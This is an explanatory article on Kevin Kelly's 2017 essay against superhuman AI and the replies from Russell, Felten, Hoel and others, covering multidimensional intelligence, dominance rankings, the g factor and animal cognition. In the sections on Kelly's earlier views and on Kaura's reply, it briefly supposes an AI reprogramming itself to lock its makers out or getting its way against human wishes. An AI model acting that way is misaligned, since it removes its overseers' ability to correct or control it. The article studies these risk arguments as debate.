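# Kevin Kelly's 2017 Essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" and the Replies to It

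## What did Kevin Kelly argue in 2017, and who answered?

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI* is an essay by the American editor and writer Kevin Kelly about the fear that computers will outgrow human intelligence and drive humanity extinct. Backchannel, a technology magazine at Wired, published it on 25 April 2017 under the longer title *The AI Cargo Cult: The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, and Kelly posted it on his own site, The Technium, two days later. Kelly argues that the fear rests on five assumptions for which nobody has evidence, and that five contrary claims, which he calls heresies, have more evidence. Over the next few years, computer scientists and bloggers wrote replies, and a neuroscientist extended his argument.

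Kelly, who is not an AI researcher, was the founding executive editor of Wired and had earlier edited and published the Whole Earth Review, according to a biographical note from April 2017. The economist Noah Smith, introducing an interview with Kelly on the blog Noahpinion, credits him with helping to form a worldview that influenced generations of technology founders. The Long Now Foundation, a body for long-term thinking that Kelly co-founded, described the essay as popular. Kelly writes in the essay that AI will have more power to change the world than any earlier invention and will have remade everything in our lives by the end of the century. He disputes the idea that one machine will be superior to humans.

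The dispute involves four separate ideas, and several of the people in it believe in some and doubt the rest. *Superintelligence*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book of that name, is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans across many general cognitive domains. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a lower bar, is AI that can do the full range of cognitive work that humans do. In an *intelligence explosion*, AI that can improve AI would produce ever more capable successors at a rising pace. People who expect one often speak of "the Singularity", and Kelly calls them Singularitans. *AI risk* here means the possibility that highly capable AI with goals at odds with ours causes human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

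### Whom Kelly was answering

Kelly begins with the question he says audiences ask him most, which is whether machines will become so much smarter than us that they take our jobs and resources, and we die out. He names five people who think this could very well happen: the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris, and Bill Gates of Microsoft.

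Kelly mentions Bostrom for a diagram in *Superintelligence*, a line with small animals at the low end and geniuses at the high end, but does not discuss the book's arguments. Yet the book contributed a lot to the alarm Kelly was answering. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", in a message The New York Times reprinted in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018).

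Kelly also reports that at a recent conference "a panel of nine of the most informed gurus on AI" all agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far away. He does not say which conference. It was almost certainly the one that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017. Ariel Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, gives the programme. On the afternoon of 7 January, in a session titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", nine people sat on a panel about what would follow if AGI arrived:

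- Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell
- David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University
- Elon Musk
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype
- Nick Bostrom
- Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and best-known prophet of the Singularity, then at Google
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley
- Sam Harris
- Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind

Harris's website lists the same nine, with Tegmark as moderator. The other large panel that day, on how to create human-level AI, had eight members, so it does not match.

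It is less clear whether the nine agreed on quite what Kelly says they did. The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us all* (2017) reports that the panel unanimously answered yes when asked whether superintelligence is *possible*. That is a weaker claim than "inevitable", and it doesn't address whether superintelligence is "not far away". The nine also didn't represent the full range of views in the field. Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Yann LeCun, three prominent AI researchers, spoke on other panels at the same conference, and Russell later quoted all three as people who played the danger down. Kelly did have opponents of real standing, but the "orthodoxy" he opposed was one side of an ongoing debate among experts.

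### The five assumptions and the five counter-claims

Kelly sets out two numbered lists, one after the other. Side by side, and in slightly plainer words than his, they run as follows.

| | What believers in a takeover assume, according to Kelly | What Kelly holds instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase |
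| 2 | We will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either |
| 3 | We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain the emulation of human thinking in other media |
| 4 | Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| 5 | Once superintelligence is exploding, it can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

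Kelly's five numbered assumptions and counter-claims don't quite match, and the first pair is the worst fit. Its assumption is about how fast intelligence is growing, while its counter-claim is about how many dimensions intelligence has. The two are linked, because nobody can say that a quantity is doubling if it has no single scale, but Kelly doesn't argue against exponential growth itself until the fourth heading.

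The two sides contradict each other in the second row, but not necessarily in the third, where the assumption is that something can be done and the counter-claim is that it would cost a great deal. Kelly accepts that any computer could in principle emulate human thinking (reproduce its workings step by step) given unlimited time and memory, so a reader could accept both claims in that row.

The fourth counter-claim, "Dimensions of intelligence are not infinite", could mean that the number of dimensions is finite or that each dimension has a limit. Kelly's discussion shows that he means the second, because he is willing to suppose hundreds of dimensions, each with a limit.

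As for the fifth row, an AI with laboratories, data and time might solve most of our problems even if intelligence were only one of the things it used. Kelly's real objection is to the assumed speed. He adds the word "quickly" when he restates the assumption in the body of the essay, and nearly all of his argument there depends on it.

Kelly's essay shifts between different claims. He introduces the five assumptions as the ones behind a superhuman intelligence "arising soon". A few lines later he treats them as the foundations of a superhuman AI takeover, and by the end of the introduction he calls superhuman AI itself "a kind of myth". These claims concern when superhuman AI will arrive, what will happen next, and whether it can exist, and an argument against one may not affect the others. Whether AI is improving exponentially, for instance, affects the date but has little bearing on the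 possibility. Kelly also claims less than his title suggests. He writes that the assumptions might turn out to be true but lack evidence, and he ends by putting the probability of an AI singularity above zero.

None of the five assumptions is about what an AI would want, or whether people could correct it if it wanted the wrong thing. Kelly had an answer to that once. In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, an earlier piece in reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and others, he made four points:

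- AI was not improving exponentially.
- If its decisions displeased us, we would reprogram it.
- An AI that reprogrammed itself so as to lock its makers out was the least likely of many scenarios.
- The need to teach machines ethics was an opportunity to sharpen our own.

Kelly repeats the first of these almost unchanged in the 2017 essay, including his report that AI researchers could show him exponential growth in the inputs but none in the output. He drops the second and third, which are about control, and instead says briefly near the end that we should engineer friendly AI and work out how to give it values that match ours. The people he was criticising had been saying something close to this.

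### Kelly's picture: many alien minds

Kelly also forecasts that artificial minds will be to human minds as aircraft are to birds. Early inventors took inspiration from flapping wings, but the design that worked was a fixed wing with a propeller, a way of flying that no animal uses. He calls this "alien flying" and expects engineers to invent alien thinking in the same way, with many small, narrow modes of thought for particular jobs and some large complexes of them. Solving the hardest problems in science and business may then take two steps, inventing a new kind of mind and then combining it with ours. Kelly thinks "different" is the accurate word for such a mind, though we'll be tempted to call it smarter than us, and he sees the difference as its main benefit.

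Kelly argues that many of these minds will beat us at something, as his calculator and a search engine's memory already do. He rules out a single entity that does everything we do better. He compares minds to physical machines. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any human being, yet no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He therefore expects the so-called intelligence explosion to look like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago, and he prefers to call the resulting minds "extra-human" rather than "superhuman".

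Kelly denies that a machine could be superior to humans in all general domains, which sets a high standard for his opponents to meet. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires great superiority in many general domains, but not all. A machine could in principle meet that definition without refuting Kelly if it were far better than any human at nearly everything that matters but still worse than a child at something.

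Kelly lists 26 kinds of mind that might be superior to ours in some way, to show how varied minds could be. They include a slow mind with a vast memory, a global mind made of millions of dumb ones, a mind that can never forget anything, and a mind that is half machine and half animal. Two entries seem to conflict with the rest of the essay. One is a general problem-solving mind without self-awareness, although his second counter-claim is that AIs will not have general-purpose minds. The other is a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a still greater one, and so on. This is an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't call it that. Kelly could fairly answer that he was listing what is conceivable, not what is likely. But if both minds are possible, his disagreement with Bostrom is about how likely they are, and the word "meaningless" in his first counter-claim seems too strong.

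The "cargo cult" of the title comes from his closing pages. During the Second World War, aircraft dropped food and goods on islands in Micronesia, and afterwards, Kelly writes, religious cults formed there to pray for the planes' return. He suggests that people a century from now may see the expectation of superhuman AI the same way.

### The people who replied

Of the four main critics, Stuart Russell and Michael Anissimov are writers on AI risk. The blogger Kaura uses concepts from the AI risk literature but is undecided about its conclusion. Ed Felten comes from outside that literature.

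Unlike the other replies, Anissimov's predates the 2017 essay. *Think Twice: A Response to Kevin Kelly on 'Thinkism'* (2013) answers "Thinkism", a 2008 essay in which Kelly first made what became his fifth point, so it applies to the 2017 essay only where that essay repeats the earlier one. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, identified Anissimov as a blogger on transhumanism (the movement to enhance human beings through technology). When he announced the post on LessWrong, a forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared, he described it as a summary of reasons to think superintelligence would be "a fairly big deal".

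Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered the essay itself in 2017 in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He is not an enthusiast for the Singularity. The post says it is not imminent, and in January 2018 Boing Boing recommended his work as a critical perspective on the idea. But he thought machine intelligence would almost certainly surpass ours eventually, "quite possibly within our lifetimes". His reply is useful because he had little stake in defending the Singularity. He left most of Kelly's counter-claims unchallenged and disputed the inference that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions.

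Kelly's most important ally was Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist whose doctorate was on mathematical measures of how far a system forms an integrated whole. In *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, first published in July 2017, Hoel argued that all five of Kelly's objections have the same source. Kelly has an "evolutionary" view, on which an intelligence is an adaptation to some niche in the huge space of possible problems. His opponents have what Hoel calls a "deistic" view, on which intelligence runs along a single scale from rocks to something near omniscience. Hoel then stated a principle that Kelly had only hinted at, that whatever makes a mind better at some problems makes it worse at others. In a later note he stands by the principle and still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, but he now expects human-equivalent general AI within his lifetime, which is a considerable retreat from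 Kelly's second counter-claim.

A blogger at The New Atlantis called the essay great, though he said he was no great fan of Kelly's futurism, and added a moral objection to ranking minds on one scale of general intelligence. He warned that this has historically gone together with ranking their worth, and he did not want the habit extended to machines.

Kaura's post, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, replies to both Kelly and Hoel, so it dates from July 2017 or later. Kaura claims no professional standing and describes sitting on an "increasingly uncomfortable fence" about whether AI will end in disaster. The post is the fullest of the replies and the only one to comment on all five counter-claims. Kaura concedes at the start that no intelligence is infinite, that there is little evidence that improvement would be exponential, that silicon may never do human-style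 thinking as efficiently as a brain, and that nothing is perfectly general. Kaura then argues that an AI could be dangerous without any of these properties.

As Hoel mentions, Kelly also discussed these issues in 2017 with Sam Harris, one of the people his essay names, on Harris's podcast. In December of that year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had argued much as Kelly and Hoel did that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The reply is relevant here only where Chollet's arguments coincide with Kelly's.

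Russell, the critic with the most authority, replied last. He co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, and had sat on the panel of nine. In October 2019 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published his *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, which he based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*. He calls Kelly "a remarkably perceptive technology commentator" but places his argument among the "forms of denial". He quotes one sentence of the essay, the first counter-claim, and answers it by comparing humans with chimpanzees. He doesn't attribute any of the other four counter-claims to Kelly. However, his list of arguments that he says hardly merit refutation includes an unattributed one much like the fourth, that no physical quantity is infinite and so intelligence isn't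 either.

Russell's version of Kelly's argument reached a wider public through the blogger Scott Alexander, who reprinted the passage with approval in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020). Alexander thought that objections to Russell's modest thesis tended to sound like "maybe there's no such thing as intelligence", and that Russell was right to treat them with contempt. If he meant Kelly, the description is inaccurate, because Kelly thinks there are many kinds of intelligence and objects to ranking them on a single scale.

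## If intelligence has many dimensions, can one mind be smarter than another?

Kelly's first counter-claim matters most because, if "smarter than humans" means nothing, there is no need to argue about when such a machine will arrive or what it will do. It is also the one that Felten and Russell both attacked. Kelly's argument for it on The Technium begins with evolution.

Kelly argues that "there is no ladder of intelligence," just as there is no ladder of evolution, though many people picture one that climbs from fish through reptiles and mammals to humans. He prefers a disk-shaped diagram of evolution that David Hillis of the University of Texas drew from DNA evidence, with the earliest life at the centre and every living species on the rim. Humans are on the rim next to cockroaches, clams and bacteria. The ancestors of each reproduced successfully for three billion years without a break,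 so all are equally evolved.

That "likewise" isn't justified. The species on the rim have all had equally long to evolve, but we can still rank them by a particular trait. Cheetahs, for example, are faster than tortoises. The disk removes one bad reason for believing in a ladder of intelligence, the idea that evolution was progressing towards humans, but it doesn't show that there is no ladder.

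Kelly has better evidence from animals. If intelligence were one dimension, he argues, we should be able to rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses, whales and gorillas from least to most intelligent, and no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. He rejects the idea that animals don't differ in intelligence, because zoology has found many differences in how they think. He allows that they could all have the same "general intelligence", but says nobody has a way to measure it. We have many measures of many kinds of cognition instead. Kelly says a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, far more than a human could, while other parts of its mind are dim compared with ours. The admiring blogger at The New Atlantis called the mistake Kelly was attacking "false reification", a Marxist term that here means treating intelligence as a single, bounded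 thing.

Kelly concluded from this that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Felten's reply for Princeton CITP separated the premise, that intelligence has many dimensions, from the conclusion, that nobody can compare whole minds. He was neutral on the premise, because he had no informed opinion about human psychology and saw no reason to assume that machine intelligence would have the same structure as ours. AI researchers in 2017 were mostly building separate solutions to separate problems, which fit Kelly's view, but Felten thought these solutions could later be unified. He flatly rejected the conclusion, even granting the premise.

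Kelly says that squirrels exceed humans in one type of cognition and fall short in others, so he accepts comparisons of one ability at a time. Those are sometimes enough to compare two whole minds, so one mind can be smarter than another even if intelligence has many dimensions.

### Dominance

One mind *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every ability and better in at least one. Here are three imaginary minds with their abilities scored out of ten.

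| | Recall | Reasoning | Social judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Mind B | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Mind C | 9 | 4 | 5 |

A dominates B because it is better at recall and social judgement and equal at reasoning, so B can't rank higher however the abilities are weighted. C remembers more than A but reasons less well, so someone might prefer C as a reliable witness and A as a judge. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because only some pairs can be ranked. Kelly is right that the three minds don't form a ladder, but one mind can still rank above another.

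Dominance also avoids part of the measurement problem that Kelly raises. He points out that we have no good way to say whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, and he thinks smartness has the same problem. But we can test for dominance without a common unit for adding recall to reasoning. We only need to compare two minds on each ability separately, and Kelly makes comparisons of that kind himself.

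The drawback is that dominance is a very strict standard. Suppose that abilities are independent, there are no ties, and we draw two minds at random. Each mind has a 1/2 chance of winning on any one ability, so its chance of winning on all n is (1/2)ⁿ. Either mind could be the winner, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is one pair in four with three abilities, one in 512 with ten, and one in 524,288 with twenty. Kelly is willing to suppose hundreds of dimensions, and with that many, almost no random pair could be ranked by dominance.

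One version of Kelly's claim therefore holds up well. If minds were like this, then for nearly every pair, we couldn't say which was smarter until we decided which abilities mattered more. But the calculation assumes that abilities are independent. If minds that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, dominance becomes much more common, and if strength in one ability comes with weakness in another, it becomes even rarer. The calculation also assumes that minds are drawn at random, whereas engineers can find the ability on which a machine trails and work on that.

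### What a centre fielder shows

Felten's example is a baseball centre fielder, who covers the middle of the outfield and also bats. The player has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, hit accurately and hit with power. These are separate skills, but every major-league centre fielder is far better at the position than Felten because they are all far better than him at each skill. Intelligence could work the same way. If it does, Felten expected machines to pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, after a long period in which each side was better at some things. He thought that period had begun years earlier.

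The example compares professionals with a computer scientist, and it is useful partly because of its limits. One professional may well not dominate another, since one may run faster and the other hit harder. When neither dominates, clubs still have to choose, and they compare the two by judging how much each skill contributes to winning games.

The first reader to comment under Felten's post largely agreed with him but thought the analogy assumed what it needed to prove. The reader said we mostly know a centre fielder's component skills and can measure them very objectively, but questioned whether we understand intelligence as well. The reader also suspected that if machine intelligence works by different mechanisms from ours, people who call it superior are using the word in a new sense and so changing the standard of comparison.

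This objection is serious, but it doesn't make the comparison meaningless. Without a full list of the abilities that make up intelligence, we can't confirm that a machine dominates us, but the statement that it does would still mean something, and we could refute it by finding one ability at which the machine was worse. However, anyone can make dominance harder to achieve by dividing abilities more finely or adding obscure ones, such as memory for the locations of acorns, so without some rule about which abilities count, the answer depends on who writes the list.

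The same reader argued that the "cognitive challenges" AI researchers work on are really problems in the world that we want computers to solve. The reader suggested that we can compare two systems on such problems without knowing what faculties produce their performance, or whether those faculties are alike.

### Russell and the chimpanzee

Russell accepts more of Kelly's premise than his tone suggests. He agrees that people can't be ranked strictly by intelligence, since one person may have more spatial but less social intelligence than another. He thinks this is even truer of machines and calls it "quite meaningless" to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, with that of Google's search engine.

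Russell then gives two answers to Kelly. The first again relies on dominance. A machine could exceed human capabilities "in all relevant dimensions of intelligence", which would make it smarter than a human even by Kelly's strict standards. Russell calls this a "rather strong assumption" and says he doesn't need it. His second answer is that if Kelly were right, it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, because chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do, even for sequences of digits, and Russell counts short-term memory as a relevant dimension of intelligence. He adds that this is "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because we allow it.

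Scott Alexander, at Slate Star Codex, praised Russell's reply for showing that Kelly's argument proves too much. If Kelly's reasoning worked, it would also rule out something that everyone can see is true for all practical purposes. Alexander's one regret was that Russell hadn't mentioned *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. This parody applies similar arguments to size, which also has several dimensions, and concludes that no machine could ever be larger than a human being, though lorries clearly are.

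Kelly could accept the conclusion about chimpanzees and say that they and humans are just different, since he had already put a gorilla among the animals that nobody can rank. But he can't draw any reassurance from that, and here Russell's point is strong. If one species can control another's survival without being "smarter" in Kelly's sense, then showing that machines will never be "smarter" in that sense doesn't show that we are safe from them.

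### Do chimpanzees have better memories than we do?

The best-known evidence for Russell's remark about digits comes from Kyoto University. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes an experiment with six chimpanzees who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9 on a touch screen. Five numerals appeared in scattered positions for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. The shortest exposure leaves no time to move the eyes around the screen. Nine university students did worse as the exposure got shorter. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu did about equally well at all three exposures and clearly beat the students at the two shorter ones.

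But Ayumu was one of only two chimpanzees in that comparison, and the other, his mother Ai, scored below the students' average. The chimpanzees also had far more practice, with ten sessions of fifty trials each to the students' one. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice at the task, and their accuracy matched Ayumu's, about 79 per cent at the shortest exposure. In 2010, Cook and Wilson gave two more people the same training as Ayumu, and they reached 93 and 97 per cent. Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh (2013), in *Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia*, cite that result and conclude that Ayumu's working memory is not superior to a human's.

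Matsuzawa (2021), in *Primate Memory*, agrees that people improve with practice, but still maintains that no human has ever matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals. In that task, the numerals stay visible until the subject touches the first one. People can typically do it too, but they spend ten to twenty seconds memorising the positions. Both sides could be right, because the trained humans caught up with Ayumu on a different task, in which five numerals were shown for a fifth of a second.

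Humans do far better than chimpanzees on broader measures. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the experiments and estimated that a chimpanzee can hold 2 ± 1 items in working memory, against the classic figure of 7 ± 2 for adult humans. They put chimpanzees' overall performance at the level of a child of four or five. Some of their evidence comes from wild chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea. About a quarter of them never learn to crack nuts, which requires combining an anvil, a nut and a hammer. Some put the nut on the anvil and hit it with a fist. The estimate of 2 ± 1 partly assumes that a given task requires the same amount of memory from both species, so the exact number is uncertain, but the gap is large. Read and colleagues also divide working memory, which Russell called one dimension, into separate systems for holding information,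 setting goals and directing attention.

The fact Russell cites is therefore in doubt, but his argument doesn't depend on it. If chimpanzees beat us at some mental ability, then our power over them shows that one species can control another without being at least as good at everything. If they beat us at nothing, then "smarter than a chimpanzee" has a clear meaning: at least as good at every mental ability, and better at some.

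### Is it intelligence that gives us power over chimpanzees?

The question of why humans have the upper hand is more damaging for Russell. His comparison suggests that we have it because each human is smarter than any other animal. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which lists weak points in the argument for AI risk, includes the objection that human success doesn't come from individual intelligence.

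Research on cultural evolution offers a good deal of support for that. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* argues that fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by a whole population over many generations, can produce things far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent. One of its examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, which people make edible by long leaching and toasting. The amounts of cyanide that do harm over the years are too small to taste, so a clever person reasoning alone from taste would have stopped too early.

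In *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007), Herrmann and colleagues compared individuals by giving a battery of tasks to 105 German toddlers aged about two and a half and 106 chimpanzees, most of them much older. The two groups did about equally well on tasks involving the physical world, but the toddlers did better on social ones. The researchers took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. But toddlers' results are a poor guide to adults' abilities. Read and colleagues report that a later study by Wobber and colleagues extended the comparison from age two to four, and found that children start out even with the apes on the physical tasks and then outperform them.

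Humans probably have power over chimpanzees both because adult humans reason better than adult chimpanzees and because humans have social abilities that let them learn from one another and keep what they learn. Most of what makes us dangerous to other species, from rifles to bulldozers, is the accumulated work of many people. This weakens one use of Russell's comparison. A machine that thinks somewhat better than any individual human would not automatically have the power over humanity that we have over chimpanzees, because it would be up against everything humans have collectively stored and organised.

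Kaura's *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* concedes that no individual starting from scratch could have achieved any of our impressive cognitive feats, and says a dangerous AI would have to outdo humans "as a collective". But Kaura argues that human groups pool their thinking through language, which is slow and vague, and that their members largely duplicate one another's abilities. Kaura thinks an artificial system could probably link its parts more directly and with less repetition, but cites no experiment to show this. Still, if sharing knowledge is what gave humans their power, machines that shared knowledge well would have the same advantage, so the cultural explanation of human intelligence supports Kelly less than it first seems to.

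### Which abilities should count?

Kaura's main answer to Kelly is that most dimensions of intelligence don't matter to the question people are worried about. The skills that matter are those an agent needs to predict and influence the world. Whether we call a high level of those skills "higher intelligence" or "a different thinking style" makes no difference to anyone who has to compete with an agent that has them. Kaura compares humans with tardigrades, microscopic animals so hardy that they might survive extinction events we wouldn't. Neither species is better at everything, but humans could clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they wanted to, and tardigrades could hardly do the same to us.

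That amounts to weighting the abilities, as a baseball club does, and there is a formal definition of intelligence that does it for every problem at once. Two computer scientists, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed it, and Kaura mentions it as one of the approaches Hoel had suggested. An agent's intelligence is its total score over all the problems a computer program could pose, with simpler problems counting for more:

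Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is a problem, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected score on that problem, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the problem. Each extra bit halves the problem's weight. A toy case with three problems shows the effect of the weights.

| Description length | Weight | Mind D's score | Mind E's score |
|---|---|---|---|
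| 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Neither mind dominates the other. With these weights, D totals 0.575 and E totals 0.5625, so D is slightly more intelligent. If all three problems counted equally, E would lead by 2.2 to 1.5. But a mind that dominates another gets the higher total under any set of positive weights. A weighted sum therefore keeps every ranking that dominance gives and also ranks the pairs that dominance leaves open, though how it ranks those pairs depends on the weights chosen.

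Kelly could fairly reply that nobody has shown that any one set of weights is right. Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the programming language used to describe the problems, and no general procedure can compute K, so nobody can calculate a real mind's exact score. Because their definition covers every possible problem, it also includes many that no one will ever face. Kaura makes the same complaint and would count only the problems that bear on manipulating the world.

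Kaura admits that we don't know very well which skills would let a machine get its way when humans wanted something else, and thinks human-style thinking is probably not the best way to do it. Nobody can therefore tell in advance how dangerous a given machine would be. But the weight given to each skill is no longer arbitrary, because it depends on how much that skill would help the machine get its way. Whether a machine could get its way has an answer even if "intelligence" has no agreed definition.

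### The prediction that nobody refuted

These replies refute Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because dominance gives the phrase one clear sense and a weighting chosen for a purpose gives it another. But in the essay on The Technium, Kelly also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", which could be true even if his argument about meaning is bad.

Felten's centre fielders show that superiority in every component skill is possible, but not that anyone will build a machine that has it. He expected machines to overtake us in more and more dimensions but gave no reason to think they would overtake us in all of them. Russell treated that possibility as a strong assumption that his argument didn't need. Kelly bases his prediction that no machine will surpass us in every dimension on his comparison with physical machines and on a claim under his second heading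 about trade-offs between abilities.

The prediction is also vague about which humans a machine should be compared with. Kelly compares physical machines with an average human. To be smarter than *all* humans in the sense of dominance, a machine would have to equal or beat the best person alive at each ability, which is far harder. A single exception is enough to keep the prediction true, so it gets safer with every ability we add to the list. Russell and Kaura could accept the whole prediction and still worry about a machine that outdid every human at science, strategy, persuasion and engineering.

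## Do mental abilities rise together or vary independently?

If ten abilities vary independently, one mind dominates the other in only one random pair in 512, but people's abilities don't vary independently. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds too. Kaura's *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* uses this correlation against Kelly and Hoel. Kelly complained on The Technium that we have "no single metric" for general intelligence, but psychologists have had a candidate for humans for more than a century.

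### The general factor in people

If a few thousand people take a dozen varied tests, nearly every pair of tests will correlate positively. Psychologists summarise the pattern by finding the one weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. That sum, or a close relative of it, is the general factor, *g*. In the simplest case, where each of k tests correlates with every other to the same degree r, the share of the differences that it captures is

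(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

A single factor can explain 10 per cent of the variation in scores on ten unrelated tests, and 40 per cent if the tests all correlate at 1/3. For real tests on people, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, put the typical share at about 40 per cent, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts it at 40 to 60. The existence of this general factor, called *g*, is no longer very controversial, which Burkart and colleagues credit to John Carroll's 1993 analysis of more than 460 data sets.

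A factor of that size makes dominance far more common. If ten abilities all correlate with each other at 1/3 and scores follow a bell curve, one of two random people will beat the other at all ten about one time in eleven, or about 45 times as often as if the abilities were independent. In the other ten pairs out of eleven, each person is better at something. Kelly is wrong that human abilities have no common measure, but *g* leaves about 40 to 60 per cent of the differences between people unexplained.

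A common factor can arise without any general ability, as Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. Suppose a mind consists of 100 independent processes, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, and a large general factor will appear. In a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate in early childhood and then help each other grow, as when a bigger vocabulary helps a child follow an argument.

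Krakauer therefore separates *g* as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from *g* as a cause, which is disputed. Independently made sets of tests yield general factors that correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts school results, job performance and health. But overlapping mental processes, or abilities that strengthen one another, could produce the same results. Kelly himself calls the components of thinking "co-dependent, and co-created", which is close to mutualism, so he could accept the statistics and still see the mind as a society of many parts.

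*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that the general factor describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one member is. A factor that explains differences among people may therefore not explain the differences between people and squirrels.

### Animals within a species, and across species

Researchers have looked for a general factor within single species by testing many individuals on several tasks. Mice are the best-studied animals. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the differences between mice in repeated experiments with five learning tasks, and most of the birds tested gave similar results. Song sparrows are an exception, with two factors. *A Modular Mind?* gives a wider range for mice, 23 to 44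 per cent.

These shares are similar to the human one, but they make the mice's abilities look more closely correlated than they are. Five unrelated tasks would give a share of 20 per cent, and a share of 40 per cent requires an average correlation of only 0.25. The bird evidence is weaker still. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that other such studies typically tested fewer than 20 animals, and in three of them between 6 and 12 of the 15 correlations fell below 0.25. Low correlations don't prove Kelly right, though, because they could come from imprecise measurement, as *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* explains.

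Burkart and colleagues concluded that the evidence is consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that researchers still need to check, especially in primates, whether the statistical factor reflects reasoning and flexible behaviour. Their article drew sharp replies. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, called general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) stated their objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and also had misgivings about ranking species by cognitive ability.

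Kelly was in effect asking for that ranking when he challenged his readers to put a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and a gorilla in order. The biggest attempt at one came out three years before his essay. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes how Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it and had to search in the new place. In the other, it learned to reach round the side of an opaque cylinder for food, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of grabbing straight at the visible food. Absolute brain size was the best predictor of a species' success.

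So there was some evidence for ranking animals on a single line, at least for one ability, but the ranking has not held up well across all animals. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalysed the first task and found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance. It adds that the link MacLean and colleagues found with brain size was significant in monkeys and apes but not in other mammals. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, discusses an experiment in which birds equalled primates with much larger brains on a self-control task. Even a clean ranking on self-control would leave out animals' other mental abilities. Kelly's scepticism about ranking species on a single line was justified.

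Kelly's favourite example is less secure. He gives no source for his claim that a squirrel remembers the exact location of several thousand acorns for years. Squirrels do dig up buried nuts, but they might smell them or dig in likely spots. A proper test of memory would have to show that squirrels go to their own nuts in preference to others buried nearby, and supporting Kelly's claim would require that result for thousands of nuts over several years. Without that evidence, his figures deserve little weight.

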